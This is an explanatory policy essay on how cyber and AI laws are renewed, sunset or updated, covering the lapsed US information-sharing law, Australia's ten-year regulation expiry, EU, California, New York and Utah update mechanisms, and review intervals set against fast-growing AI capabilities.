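The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of cyberattacks with the government or with each other. Both parties broadly support it. Congress gave it ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025.

Congress revived the government's cyber information-sharing law in November 2025 and has since extended it for months at a time in spending bills. The law has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension runs to December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

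Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants to add a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts. The provision has little to do with whether companies should share warnings about attacks.

Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to include a ten-year renewal of an information sharing law in the annual defense bill, arguing that AI has made fast sharing more urgent. Only the House version of the bill contains one, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

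The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share such warnings, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from joining in. He would like Congress to update the law for AI, for example by covering attacks that copy a model through distillation. The expiry date was a good opportunity to do that, but Congress has spent more than a year arguing over whether to keep the old text.

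### Australia's ten-year rule

Australia makes renewal easier. Under its Legislation Act 2003, most regulations expire about ten years after registration, while the acts of Parliament that authorize them do not. The attorney-general gives Parliament a list of expiring regulations about 18 months before they expire. The responsible department can let a regulation expire, rewrite it or make it again, and either house of Parliament can vote to keep it for another ten years.

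No single legislator can block renewal the way Paul has, because the government can remake a regulation without a new law. The long notice also helps companies plan. But a busy department can reissue an old text with few changes, so the system relies on officials wanting to do a proper review.

Ten years is also a very long time in AI. A regulation registered in December 2016, before OpenAI released its first GPT model, would only now be reaching its expiry date.

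### Updating powers in AI law

AI laws mostly use review clauses and delegated powers, which leave the rule in place if nobody acts.

| Law or proposal | How it can change | If nobody acts | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: compute threshold | The Commission amends it by delegated act | 10^25 FLOP stays | Not by September 2026 |
| EU AI Act: general review | The Commission reports by August 2029, then every four years | The Act continues | Not yet due |
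| California Senate Bill 53: definitions | A state department recommends changes every year | The definitions stay | First report due January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | A new state office assesses large developers and reports every year | The law continues | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Utah AI Policy Act | Sunset clause | The law ends | Extended once, to July 2027 |
| Proposed US ban on state AI rules, 2025 | Sunset clause after ten years | States may regulate again | Never enacted |

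As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts lasts five years but renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, whereas an ordinary sunset clause would end that power unless lawmakers voted to extend it.

The Commission has moved faster when it did not have to amend the Act. In April 2025 it consulted on guidelines that would treat models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP as general-purpose, and in the final version that July it raised the figure to 10^23. Guidelines are quick to change because they don't bind the courts, but companies can rely on them less for the same reason.

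California's legislature kept more control. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have had a state agency update the compute threshold by regulation. Under Senate Bill 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and legislators must pass another law to adopt them. This protects developers from a sudden administrative change, but the current threshold of 10^26 FLOP will stay in place if the legislature is too busy to change it.

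Utah has gone through a full sunset cycle. Its AI Policy Act of 2024, which required some businesses to tell people when they were dealing with AI, was due to expire in May 2025. That spring lawmakers extended it by about two years and narrowed the disclosure duty. The act also set up an office that can offer companies temporary relief from state rules while it studies a new use of AI. The office studied mental health chatbots first, and Utah passed a law on them in 2025. One small state is limited evidence, but the deadline and the office's study both led to changes in the rules.

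In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Senators discussed shortening the ban to five years, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An expiry date made sense for a ban on regulation, because state protections could have returned if Congress did nothing, but ten years was too long. If the longest AI time horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would double 17 times in that period.

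### Who should do the updating?

Several proposals would make updating continuous. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, the governance scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reject the idea that governments get only one chance to regulate AI. They recall that officials in the early days of steam trains worried about passengers suffocating at high speed and neglected exploding boilers. They argue that regulators should expect similar mistakes and keep gathering evidence and correcting their rules. They acknowledge that this is difficult because rules are hard to agree on and institutions prefer to leave them alone. Their article doesn't specify what finding should lead to a change or who should decide, and most of the earlier disputes were about those questions.

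In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to build the ability to regulate before deciding how much to regulate, through reporting duties, whistleblower protections, testing capacity and definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute. They expect taxpayers to bear the cost and companies to face almost no burden. They want governments to start now mainly because expertise takes years to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will be unprepared when it comes.

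To update a threshold sensibly, an agency has to know what the threshold is for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that a clear statement of the desired outcome can guide the choice of threshold. Senate Bill 53 includes such a statement for the department, which is that "frontier model" should cover models at the frontier. The threshold will therefore tend to rise, and a model dangerous enough to regulate in 2026 may fall outside the definition a few years later, even though it is no less dangerous.

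US export controls on computers provide a longer record of delegated updating. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of machines above a set speed, and presidents could raise the limit after giving Congress notice, at first of 180 days. They raised it to 85 billion theoretical operations per second in January 2001 and to 190 billion a year later. In 2006 the Commerce Department also replaced the unit of measurement. A limit written into statute would have been harder to keep current. But those increases all loosened the rule, as computer makers wanted. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that officials had not adequately analyzed the latest one.

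Frequent technical updates raise the risk of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Every affected company will read a notice about a change to a FLOP threshold, but few members of the public will. The companies also hold most of the evidence. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public-private partnership to set AI standards, with private firms checking compliance, and includes measures against capture. Industry participation would bring in expertise that governments lack, but it would also give companies a say in the tests they have to pass.

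Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, proposes that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, compare the predicted costs and benefits of major rules with the actual results, starting with a pilot study. These officials are more independent than the people who wrote the rules, but few of them know much about AI.

All of this needs staff. Baugus and Bose estimate that reviewing and acting on a single state board can take several hundred to several thousand hours. A review of an AI threshold would need people who can run capability tests and judge whether a low score reflects weak elicitation. Without such staff, an agency with the power to update the threshold will either leave it unchanged or accept the figure that companies suggest.

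Lawmakers could try to avoid the staffing problem by writing a formula into the law that adjusts the threshold automatically, much as tax brackets rise with inflation. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP meant to track a fixed level of danger should fall to about 1.6 × 10^24 after four years. But the eight-month estimate, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is uncertain enough that the right reduction could be anywhere from 11-fold to nearly 800-fold, so someone would still have to check the formula.

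### Four-year reviews of systems that change in months

If the longest AI time horizon kept growing at either of the rates estimated in 2025, it would increase by the following factors between two reviews.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every 135 days |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| One year | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Two years | 11 | 43 |
| Four years | 116 | 1,800 |

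A numerical capability threshold that was well placed at one four-year review would almost certainly be badly placed by the next, even though the bottom row is not a forecast and a hundredfold longer horizon does not make a model a hundred times as dangerous. If new evidence arrives at a random time, the next review will also begin two years later on average, which is half the interval between reviews.

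Other parts of a law go out of date more slowly. A duty to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents or protect whistleblowers makes sense across a wide range of capabilities, and reviewing it every four years may be enough. It also takes time to see whether such a duty works, and reviewers who checked after six months would mostly find companies still setting up their procedures.

Reviewing thresholds every few months gives officials more chances to overreact to noisy test results. A minimum holding period for each threshold would limit reversals while still letting officials look at new results. Officials could also hold an early review when a specified event occurs, such as a model passing nearly every task in the test that the threshold relies on.

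Even an annual review can be slow to change rules if the reviewer has no power to act. California's Department of Technology must send its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. If legislators pass a bill adopting them that year, it will normally take effect in January 2028. By then, on the slower of the two trends, the longest time horizon would have more than tripled since the department reported.
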